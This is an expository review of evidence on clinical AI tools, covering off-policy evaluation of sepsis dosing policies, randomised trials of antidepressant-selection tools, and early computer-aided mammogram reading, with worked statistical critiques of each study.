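One estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the learned policy and the physicians. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and receive neither treatment, and 5% of them die. The other 500 are severely ill and all receive treatment, and 35% of them die, so overall mortality is 20%. Never treating matches the doctors' decisions only for the mildly ill patients, so the estimator gives everyone else a weight of zero and estimates the policy's mortality at 5%. If 70% of the severely ill would die untreated, the policy's true mortality would be 37.5%. No weighting can correct this error, because the records contain no severely ill patients who went untreated.

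A learning algorithm can make the same mistake. Gottesman and colleagues saw policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option with little or no evidence against it. The AI Clinician excludes rare transitions, which gives some protection against this.

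Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that a policy must be good if mortality is lowest where doctors' doses match it. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for three policies: the learned one, one that chose doses at random and one that gave no treatment. All three produced a U-shaped curve with the lowest mortality near a gap of zero, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often (confounding by indication). Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the highest doses that doctors gave, so the gap was often almost the same as the dose the doctor gave. A useless policy could therefore produce the AI Clinician's matching result, which makes that result very weak evidence that its policy is good.

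The learned recommendations also depended on arbitrary technical choices. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Different policies can be equally good, but a doctor would have reason to hesitate if the recommended dose depended on the random starting point.

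### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same oddity in the AI Clinician's own results. The developers had built 500 candidate models before choosing one, and in most of them a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the physicians. Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation leaves out difficult cases. If a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the physicians but hardly counts against a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

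They also rebuilt the system with their own code, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. In one example, their version recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. They argued that a reward based only on final survival keeps the software from learning how the drugs affect blood pressure. They also criticised the original system's four-hour steps and used one-hour steps in their own version. Blood pressure can crash and recover on a vasopressor within four hours, so the record for that step may show a normal average pressure alongside the drug. The software could then learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

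The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients, and said it should not be compared with the other two. They argued that their policy can't have benefited in the same way, because a bias towards untreated patients would have pushed it towards giving no vasopressor, whereas it recommends more than physicians give. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model on a small part of the data, and that one patient's chart proves little.

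The objections to the rebuilt model are fair, but the defence of the estimate is less convincing. It shows that one kind of bias is less likely, but patients whose treatment matches a policy throughout can be unusual in other ways, such as having short stays. If the method can give a high score to a policy that would kill people, a high score for another policy needs independent support.

Komorowski and colleagues offered some support by showing that clinicians already used many of the recommended treatments, which more than 5% of patients had received in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had. Even at 5%, each decision that matches the recommendation multiplies a patient's weight by about 20, and two in a row multiply it by 400, so a few patients can quickly dominate the estimate.

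They also used their model to simulate patients under physicians' usual care, and it predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with an actual 22.5%. This match shows that the model reproduces average outcomes under the old policy, but it gives little information about outcomes under a new one. They noted that treatments that improve short-term targets such as blood pressure or urine output have sometimes worsened survival, which is a good reason to reward survival itself. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was far from ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing.

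### When to add vasopressin

In the OVISS study, reported in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question. Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and may add another, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. Guidelines give little help on when to add it. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the software chose only whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose, which partly answers the complaint that the AI Clinician ignored short-term effects.

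The researchers developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the US. In the outside hospitals, the rule differed from practice mainly in how many patients it recommended treating.

| | Physicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
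| Median time from onset of shock to start | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule's estimated advantage under weighted importance sampling was 31 reward points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The points combine survival with changes in laboratory results and blood pressure, so they can't be converted into a number of lives saved. In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

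The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients in the outside hospitals. Doctors gave it to 2,362 of them at some point, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338 (14% of those treated and about 4% of all 8,884). The article's main text doesn't report an effective sample size, which would help readers judge how many patients the 31-point estimate rests on.

A separate analysis compared hours in which doctors' actions matched the rule with hours in which they didn't, after weighting for recorded differences between patients. Matching was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). This method uses far more of the data than looking for complete matches, but it depends on the records containing everything that influenced both the decision and survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result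 if it were linked to both matching and survival by a factor of about 1.46. A factor that strong is plausible in severely ill patients, and the records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had brought it under control.

The result also weakened under other reasonable assumptions. When the researchers discounted later rewards more heavily, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The result was also no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. Adjusting for hospital and intensive care unit at the Pittsburgh hospitals gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). These estimates still mostly favour the rule, but a benefit this sensitive to the assumptions could be small or absent.

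The kidney results are another reason for caution. When treatment matched the rule, patients had less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment (odds ratio 0.47). The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant survival benefit and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials did not test this rule, and better timing might matter. But the much larger effect here suggests that patients in the matching hours were healthier in ways the adjustment missed.

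### An estimate that rests on two patients

Newer methods don't remove the shortage of matching patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose doses that doctors might plausibly give, and a second model, trained on patient outcomes, to choose among eight proposals. The combined policy used a grid of 25 dose combinations, like the AI Clinician's.

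In 500 test patients, the policy's estimated value was 0.88 on a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (survival), compared with 0.67 for physicians, a difference of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.30). A value of 0.88 implies that at most 6% of patients would die, whereas 15.2% did, so once again the policy seems to prevent more than half of deaths.

Pei and colleagues report an effective sample size of 1.9, with a single patient accounting for about two thirds of the total weight. They also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues with a similar problem. The counts below for Gottesman and colleagues include every patient with any weight, so the effective sample sizes would be the same or lower.

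| Study | Policy | Test patients | Patients who count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | learned | 3,855 | 25 |
| Gottesman and colleagues | physicians' most common choice | 3,855 | 167 |
| Lee and colleagues, cited by Pei and colleagues | learned | 2,531 | 3.3 |
| Pei and colleagues | learned | 500 | 1.9 |
| Pei and colleagues | imitation of physicians | 500 | 2.5 |

The last row is the most surprising, because that model was only meant to copy physicians. Small differences between the model and the physicians multiply with each decision. If the model is 20% more likely than physicians to choose each treatment that one patient received, ten decisions give that patient a weight of 1.2^10, or 6.2. A patient whose treatments the model is 20% less likely to choose gets a weight of 0.8^10, or 0.11, so the first patient counts nearly 60 times as much as the second.

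The main estimate is "doubly robust", so it doesn't rest on those two patients alone. A model first predicts each policy's value from the training data, and the weighted test patients then correct the prediction. With so few effective patients, the correction is unreliable and the result depends heavily on the model. For a policy that chose doses at random, the method gave −1.5, which is impossible on a scale that stops at −1. Without the correction, the model's estimate for the same policy was 0.40. The confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty from training the models, so a narrow interval here is less reassuring than usual.

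Pei and colleagues got a more trustworthy result with 571 patients at a Beijing hospital. They considered only the vasopressor dose and blended each policy with physicians' estimated behaviour, which spread the weights more evenly. The estimated advantage over physicians shrank to 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.17. Past records provide much better evidence about modest changes to practice than about radical ones, but modest changes also have less room to help. Gottesman and colleagues had described this trade-off when they advised researchers to evaluate policies close to current practice.

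### Safety checks and simulated patients

The AI Clinician's developers have since checked how often it recommends something plainly dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four hazards, including leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated and giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure is already high. They then looked for these hazards in 984,269 recorded decision points.

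Physicians made one of the four unsafe choices 21,489 times (2.2%), and the original AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times. Retraining it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe choice lowered the number to 18,929, 12% fewer than the physicians. The original system also left very low blood pressure untreated less often than physicians did, which is better evidence on that question than the single patient Jeter and colleagues showed.

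This check doesn't need counterfactual outcomes, because experts decide in advance what counts as unsafe. But it covers only those four hazards, and some of the physicians' "unsafe" choices were probably deliberate, for instance in patients near the end of life. Avoiding obvious mistakes also doesn't show that the remaining recommendations are better than the physicians' choices. Festor and colleagues also estimated the policies' overall value, at 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the safer one and 0 for physicians. On the original scale of rewards, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives and 0 would mean that half die, neither of which is believable for this group of patients.

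The effect of a dosing policy also depends on whether physicians follow it. In a simulated intensive care room at Imperial College London, 38 physicians each treated six invented patients, choosing doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations and made some of them unsafe, so the experiment tested the physicians and not the AI Clinician. Physicians changed their prescription in 46% of the 228 cases. Asked to imagine that a machine was about to give the recommended dose automatically, they said they would stop it for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

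Physicians caught most of the dangerous advice, which is reassuring, although they would be busier in a real unit. The result also shows a difficulty for any learned policy, which can improve on physicians' decisions only where it recommends something different, and physicians are most likely to reject those recommendations. Off-policy estimates leave out these rejections because they are usually calculated as if doctors followed the policy almost every time.

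A silent trial, run after simulation and before use, would show whether the software can work with live data, in which laboratory results arrive late and some measurements are missing. It would also show how often the software's advice differs from what doctors do, but not whether patients do better on the recommended doses.

### What trials have randomised

No trial appears to have randomly assigned patients with sepsis to either a learned dosing policy or their physicians' own choice. Komorowski and colleagues say that their system needs prospective testing, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call specifically for randomised trials in the OVISS paper.

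On average, the AI Clinician advised less fluid and more vasopressor, and trials have tested simpler strategies of this kind. One large randomised trial, discussed in clinicians' comments on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, enrolled patients who came to emergency departments with early septic shock. One group received vasopressors early and less fluid, while the other received more fluid first and vasopressors later. Mortality after 90 days did not differ. This result makes it harder to believe that such a shift would halve deaths, but it doesn't refute the AI Clinician's policy, which gives different doses to different patients. If some patients need more fluid and others less, well-chosen individual doses could help even if a fixed strategy had no effect on average.

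Komorowski and colleagues had cited an earlier trial in which early vasopressor treatment improved control of shock. The two findings are compatible, because controlling blood pressure sooner does not necessarily save lives.

Investigators in a pilot study called CASPER plan to use software in the electronic record to randomise patients to early or standard vasopressin treatment, according to Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials. The norepinephrine dose determines when vasopressin starts, so the study tests earlier treatment in general, not the OVISS rule. The pilot is mainly meant to test whether the software can create two groups that start the drug at different times. A larger trial of the same kind could show whether earlier vasopressin helps. To show that the learned rule adds anything, investigators would have to compare it with a simple dose threshold as well as with physicians'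 choice.

Trial registers can also use "randomised" for a much weaker design, in which written cases are randomised instead of patients. Syfrah (2025) lists a study of this kind on treatment recommendations, where participants see either the software's recommendation or the decision the clinician made. This can show which advice they prefer, but no patient's treatment changes.

Insulin dosing is a more manageable problem for reinforcement learning. Gottesman and colleagues point out that diabetes software can receive a reward at every step for keeping blood sugar in range, whereas a sepsis policy may have to wait until the end of a stay for a reward based on whether the patient lived. Frequent rewards make it easier to tell which dose helped, and a trial can measure blood sugar within days. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning system for people who inject insulin several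 times a day, which its developers have tested in simulation and in patients. They also cite REINFORCE, a trial in which reinforcement learning personalised messages encouraging people to take their medication. Experimenting with messages is safer than experimenting with doses, since the software can adjust each message based on the patient's response to the last. Good blood sugar control or better adherence would still not show that a learned policy can choose vasopressor doses for someone in septic shock, where a bad choice can do harm within hours.

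## Choosing an antidepressant: three trials against the physician's own choice

Researchers have run three randomised trials of tools that guide antidepressant treatment. Such trials are easier to run than trials of vasopressor dosing, because a poor choice of antidepressant rarely does harm within hours.

Physicians can choose from more than 20 antidepressants and usually can't tell in advance which will suit a patient. Psychiatrists say a patient has responded when their symptom score falls by at least half, and is in remission when few or no symptoms remain. According to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2026 review, about 42% to 53% of patients respond to treatment. Only about a third reach remission with their first drug. A drug often takes four to six weeks to show an effect, and many patients stop before then because of side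 effects.

### Predicting remission for each drug

*Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* (Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) describes the model later used in the AID-ME trial. It is a small neural network trained on data from 9,042 patients in antidepressant trials. It uses about 25 facts about a patient's symptoms, history and background to estimate the chance of remission on a given treatment. For a new patient, the software runs the model once for each of eight drugs and two drug combinations, then shows the clinician the treatments ranked by predicted chance of remission.

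Training on trial data reduces confounding by indication, because physicians did not choose each patient's drug. But no trial included all ten treatments, and some gave every patient the same one. A drug can therefore look effective because its trials enrolled people who recover easily.

On a random held-out tenth of the patients, the model's AUC was 0.65. The researchers estimated that remission would rise from 43% to 54% if each patient received the drug with the highest predicted chance of remission. Like the liver study's estimate, this one may be inflated by the winner's curse. It is also hard to reconcile with the average gap between a patient's best and worst drug, which was 10.8 percentage points, about the same as the estimated gain. If the predictions were accurate on average, a gain that large would require nearly every patient in the original trials to have received the drug that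 the model ranked last for them.

A second estimate, based on the real outcomes of patients who happened to receive the top-ranked drug, was 55% remission. But the model usually ranked escitalopram first, and that drug had the highest remission rate in the training data. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that escitalopram accounts for much of the predicted improvement. Giving it to everyone who can take it might achieve most of the gain without a model, much as giving everyone nitrofurantoin nearly matched the algorithm in Boston.

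### Accuracy that did not leave the trial

The test patients for this model came from the same pool of trials as the training patients. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) showed how misleading such a test can be. The study used five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with about 1,500 patients in total. Its models predicted outcomes with high accuracy within the trial used to develop them, but did no better than chance in the other trials. Training on several trials together did not improve predictions for the trial left out.

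Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the trials were too different from one another. One enrolled adolescents with an average age of 15, and another enrolled people with an average age of nearly 70. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the models had too many inputs. One type used 137 and the other 217, and they were trained on at most 1,414 patients, so they could easily have overfitted.

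To test this, Hieronymus and colleagues trained models on 33 promising inputs and then added columns of random noise. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.50. The noise lowered one model's score from 0.61 to 0.53, even though the training and test patients came from the same mix of trials. With the 33 inputs alone and more patients, a combination of five models scored 0.68 on three trials not used in its training. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports balanced accuracies of about 0.64 to 0.66 for models trained on one group of patients with psychosis and tested on another.

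So psychiatric predictions can carry over to new trials, but those that do are only modestly accurate. Whichever explanation is right for the *Science* study, high accuracy within each trial was almost no guide to performance elsewhere.

### Three tools, three comparisons

The three antidepressant trials tested different kinds of help and measured different outcomes.

| | PReDicT (2021) | AID-ME (2025) | PETRUSHKA (2026) |
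|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether the current drug will work | Chance of remission with each of ten treatments | How well each drug will work and be tolerated |
| Rest of the package | Advice to change treatment if it won't | Guideline steps and symptom tracking | Patient's ranking of side-effects, shortlist of three drugs |
| Comparison group | Usual care | Questionnaire results and guideline training | Clinician's own judgement |
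| Patients | 913 randomised | 61 analysed | 540 randomised |
| Main result, tool against comparison | Response 55.9% against 51.8% | Remission 28.6% against 0% | Stopped the drug 17% against 27% |

### PReDicT: a weak prediction that changed prescriptions

In PReDicT, physicians chose the first drug themselves, from a common class called SSRIs. Patients labelled the emotions in photographs of faces and filled in a symptom questionnaire before starting the drug and again a week later. Antidepressants can make people interpret faces more positively within days, well before their mood improves. The algorithm used these early changes to predict whether the drug would work. If it predicted failure, the physician received advice to raise the dose, switch drugs or add a second one.

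*The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in five European countries, mostly in primary care. After eight weeks, the difference in response between patients whose treatment was guided by the algorithm and those treated by the physician's own choice was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.56). The result is compatible with a useful benefit or with no benefit.

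Physicians did act on the advice, changing treatment within two weeks for 65% of the patients the algorithm predicted would not respond. In the usual-care group, where physicians couldn't see the predictions, the figure was 20%. However, the algorithm was only 60% accurate in development and 57.5% accurate in the trial.

By a rough calculation, that accuracy allows little benefit. Suppose half of 1,000 patients will respond to their first prescription, and an algorithm correctly classifies 57.5% of each half. It flags about 288 people who need a change and 212 who don't. Flagging raises the rate of changes by 45 percentage points, so about 129 of the 288 get a change they would not otherwise have had, as do 96 of the 212 who didn't need one. If a change works for one in five of those who need it and harms nobody, 26 more people respond, a gain of 2.6 percentage points. The researchers had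 designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, which would have required the extra changes to work for more than three quarters of the people who needed them. Most of the changes were dose increases, and Browning and colleagues say it is doubtful that raising the dose of common antidepressants helps.

Anxiety fell 0.68 points more in the tool group by week 8, on a 21-point scale, and daily functioning was better at week 24 but not at week 48. A tool that finds the right treatment sooner would be expected to produce a temporary advantage. But these were two significant results among 14 comparisons, patients could work out which group they were in, and about 40% of the functioning scores were missing by week 24. Trained raters found almost no difference in depression between the groups at week 8.

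### AID-ME: no remissions in the comparison group

In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues randomised 47 clinicians at nine Canadian and US sites, and each patient joined their clinician's group. Clinicians in one group had a platform that showed the model's predictions, tracked symptoms and suggested the next step under Canadian guidelines. The others received guideline training and the results of the same patient questionnaires. This is a more demanding comparison than usual care, because many clinicians don't measure symptoms regularly. Patients and the people who rated their symptoms didn't know which group the patients were in.

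After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients in the tool group were in remission, compared with none of 19 in the comparison group. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But the trial stopped early because money ran out after pandemic delays, and its result depends on very few people. Benrimoh and colleagues say that about 10% of such patients, or two of 19, would normally reach remission under the comparison treatment. If two had reached remission, the same statistical test would give a probability of about 19%. The test also treats all 61 patients as independent, although many shared a clinician.

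The groups may have differed from the start because clinicians already knew whether they had the tool when they invited patients. Sixteen clinicians with the tool recruited 53 patients, while 11 without it recruited 21. Clinicians who were eager to try the platform may also have put more effort into treatment. Patients in the tool group were initially slightly more depressed, so there is no sign that these clinicians picked mild cases. The main analysis left out 11 of the tool group's 53 patients because they had no follow-up rating. Counting all 11 as not in remission would lower the group's remission rate from 29% to 23%.

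The usage records make it hard to attribute any benefit to the model. About two thirds of clinicians with the tool opened the predictions at the first treatment visit. At later visits 7% or fewer did, since the model was meant only for the initial choice. But 68% to 80% opened the guideline module at each of the three visits after the first. The platform may have helped mainly by prompting clinicians to adjust treatment when patients weren't improving.

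### PETRUSHKA: more patients stay on their drug

PETRUSHKA combines predictions with patients' preferences and shows the patient and clinician three drugs to choose from. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* explains that the tool's models draw on data from randomised trials and electronic health records. To give their preferences, patients rank common side-effects, such as weight gain or sexual problems, by how much they would mind them. In the comparison group, clinicians prescribed on their own judgement alone, according to the trial's registration with ISRCTN (2022).

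The trial took place at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, and *JAMA* published the results in March 2026. After eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients in the tool group had stopped the drug first prescribed, compared with 69 of 252 in the comparison group (relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). In the tool group, 9% stopped because of side-effects, compared with 16% in the comparison group. This is the strongest result of the three trials, because the difference is large and researchers knew the outcome for 95% of eligible patients.

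The tool also changed which drugs people took. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that 81% of the tool group received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while 52% of the comparison group received sertraline. If those three drugs are easier to tolerate on average, a general recommendation to prescribe them more often might produce part of the benefit without the tool.

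Psychiatrists plausibly need less help than general practitioners, but the trial included too few psychiatrists' patients to support some commentators' conclusion that the tool helps general practitioners more. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) gives discontinuation rates in primary care of 16% with the tool and 28% without it, and reports no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. Subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 people under psychiatrists. Five of 15 stopped in the tool group and three of 18 in the other.

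### What stopping a drug measures

An antidepressant can't help a patient who has stopped taking it. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, argues in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* that staying on the drug for two months suggests the patient tolerates it and may be benefiting.

Still, this outcome counts staying on a useless drug as a success and sensibly switching to another as a failure. By week 8, 15 patients in the tool group and 27 in the comparison group had switched to another antidepressant. Leaving out the switches, about 11% and 17% had stopped. PReDicT's algorithm was supposed to get physicians to change unsuccessful treatments early, so even a perfect version could look harmful if it were judged by how many people stayed on their first prescription.

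Patients also knew whether they had used PETRUSHKA. A person who has helped choose a drug, and believes that software matched it to them, may put up with side-effects for longer. That could be a benefit of the tool, but it would not show that the tool's predictions are accurate.

Depression and anxiety scores did not differ significantly at eight weeks. By 24 weeks, patients in the tool group rated their depression at 7.1 on a scale from 0 to 27, compared with 9.2 in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 3.1). This difference can hardly be explained just by more patients staying on their drug. If the tool kept an extra 10% of patients on treatment, their scores would have to fall by 19 points on average to lower the group's average by 1.9. The drugs may have suited people better, but patients' expectations and missing scores could also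 have contributed. Psychiatric News Alert reports that psychiatric assessors who did not know which group patients were in found no significant difference in symptoms at either time.

### How much the missing scores could change

The 24-week depression scores cover 129 of the 271 patients randomised to the tool and 129 of the 269 randomised to usual care, so more than half are missing. We can use the unadjusted averages of 7.1 and 9.2 to calculate how much the missing patients could change the result.

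| Assumption about patients without a score | Tool average minus usual-care average |
|---|---|
| Same difference between groups as in patients with scores | −2.1 |
| Same average score in both groups | about −1.0 |
| Tool patients score 1.9 points worse than usual-care patients | 0 |
| Tool patients all score 0, usual-care patients all score 27 | −15.1 |
| Tool patients all score 27, usual-care patients all score 0 | +13.1 |

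The last two rows are the strict bounds, which allow almost any result because they assume scores more extreme than anyone would expect. More plausible is the third row, where a difference of 1.9 points in the opposite direction among the missing patients would remove the benefit.

This could happen if patients who liked the tool were more willing to keep answering questionnaires when they felt well, while those it had disappointed dropped out. But more people in the usual-care group stopped their drug, and if the most depressed of them also stopped answering, the true difference would be larger than 2.1 points. Both groups had the same number of scores, but different kinds of patient may have left each group. The adjusted confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.1 points mostly reflects chance variation, and its reliability depends on the assumptions about who is missing.

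The eight-week result is much less vulnerable to missing data. About 14 eligible patients from the tool group and 13 from the comparison group were missing from the main analysis. If all 14 had stopped their drug and all 13 had continued, about 22% of the tool group and 26% of the comparison group would have stopped. This extreme assumption would shrink the difference considerably but not reverse it.

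### Separating the model from the package

The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* presents PETRUSHKA as the first mental health prediction tool with demonstrated effectiveness. In an editorial in *JAMA*, the psychiatrist Gregory Simon instead emphasised patients' preferences. The trial can't show which reading is right, because the tool group received both the predictions and the questions about side-effects. Cipriani told HCPLive the same, and said that separating their effects would take a much larger trial with a factorial design.

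In a factorial trial, researchers vary two factors independently. Everyone would see a shortlist of three drugs on the same screen, based on individual predictions for half of the patients and on each drug's average results for the other half. Within each half, researchers would ask a random half of patients about their preferences. The table shows invented rates of stopping treatment, for a setting where the rate under usual care is 27%.

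| | Average results for each drug | Individual predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences not asked | 24% | 23% |
| Preferences asked | 18% | 17% |

In this example, the complete tool lowers the rate by 10 percentage points, as in PETRUSHKA. Steering physicians towards generally better drugs accounts for three of those points, asking patients about their preferences for six, and the individual predictions for one. A trial comparing only the complete tool with usual care would give the same result if the predictions accounted for eight points and everything else for two.

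The cheaper option is to add one arm in which patients rank side-effects and see a shortlist based on average results. Comparing this arm with the complete tool would isolate the effect of the individual predictions. For AID-ME, the equivalent arm would use the same platform with the predictions switched off.

Either design needs many patients because the predictions may improve outcomes only slightly. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 265 patients per group if the true rates are 27% and 17%, about 2,600 if they are 20% and 17%, and more than 20,000 if they are 18% and 17%.

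Cipriani and colleagues considered a double-blind trial unethical. According to a passage quoted by Gratzer (2026), they reasoned that a placebo tool would give random recommendations, which could harm patients. That objection is valid for random advice, but it doesn't apply to a shortlist based on average results, which would be sensible advice for anyone. Patients and clinicians could use the real tool or one that gave this shortlist without knowing which they had. Cipriani says the next trial will be double-blind.

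There is good reason to think that a package can help without an individual prediction. In *Algorithm-guided treatment for major depressive disorder versus treatment as usual*, Rkman, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven randomised trials with more than 3,500 patients. One was PReDicT. The others used fixed steps, such as measuring symptoms at set times and changing treatment if they had not improved enough. Most found better results than usual care, although the reviewers had some concerns about bias because the treatments were not blinded.

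### Clinicians with better advice than their own

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician answered five questions without a recommendation and 12 with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor (0 points), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice.

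| Who chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with advice | 0.356 |
| Clinicians with correct advice | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice | 0.299 |
| The simulated tool alone | 0.667 |

The simulated tool scored nearly twice as high as the clinicians, yet access to it did not improve their choices. Correct advice raised their scores by 0.027, which was not statistically significant, while wrong advice lowered them by a statistically significant 0.058. Clinicians saw two correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations did not solve the problem, and the average score fell to 0.262 when wrong advice came with a list of the patient features behind it.

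The experiment may understate what a real tool could do. The researchers labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model. The scores also measure agreement with five experts, and a choice they rated as only fair might work well for a real patient. But the result does show that we can't assume clinicians with an accurate tool will do at least as well as the better of the clinician alone and the tool alone.

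Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they had no familiarity. In PETRUSHKA, however, prescribing shifted strongly towards different drugs. One likely reason is that the patient also saw the shortlist and helped choose the drug, so the clinician did not decide alone whether to follow the advice.

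## Reading mammograms: two generations of software with different results

Radiologists have had software to help them read mammograms since 1998. The early software did not measurably improve everyday screening in the United States. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists using newer software found more cancers while doing far less reading.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. If a radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Screening finds cancer in about five of every 1,000 women. Some women with a normal result develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment. These cases are called interval cancers. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards.

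### Computer-aided detection and its early tests

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection system made by R2 Technology. After a radiologist had read a mammogram, the software marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist looked again. FDA (1998) announced that the device could reduce late diagnoses caused by missed abnormalities. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported an FDA medical officer's estimate that it could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were then identifying.

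AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000) reports that R2's multicentre study collected more than 1,000 biopsy-proven cancers from nearly 300,000 screening mammograms at 13 centres. A test set is called enriched when it has a much larger share of cancers than a clinic would see. Enrichment saves a lot of work, because at five cancers per 1,000 women, researchers would need 200,000 ordinary mammograms to include 1,000 cancers.

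A test like this can show how often the software marks a cancer, but the radiologist still has to act on the mark. R2's executives nonetheless suggested that a later version could lead to early detection of 14,200 more cancers for every 100,000 found by mammography, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

Some enriched tests did include radiologists. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom had later developed an interval cancer. The software raised the share of cancers they recalled from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of women without cancer they recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. Among these women, that is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer recalled.

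At the same rates, in a real clinic where five of every 1,000 women have cancer, there would be on average half an extra cancer found and about 70 extra false alarms per 1,000 women, or roughly 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The true ratio would differ, because radiologists had already missed every cancer in this test once. But a test set in which a quarter of the women have cancer will always make false alarms look rarer, relative to cancers found, than they are in a real clinic.

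Enrichment can also change how radiologists behave. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per woman and marked something in 82% of the women without cancer. In a set with so many cancers, radiologists have good reason to take each mark seriously. In a clinic, the software would make about 2,800 marks for every 1,000 women, nearly all of them false. Radiologists would be dismissing marks constantly and could easily dismiss the few useful ones as well.

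### Computer-aided detection in ordinary clinics

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for use of the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three quarters of Medicare screening mammograms. The results in practice were disappointing. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues compared screening before and after US centres introduced the software. They found that detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though chance could explain the rise (p = 0.09). Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other studies found more false positives and higher costs.

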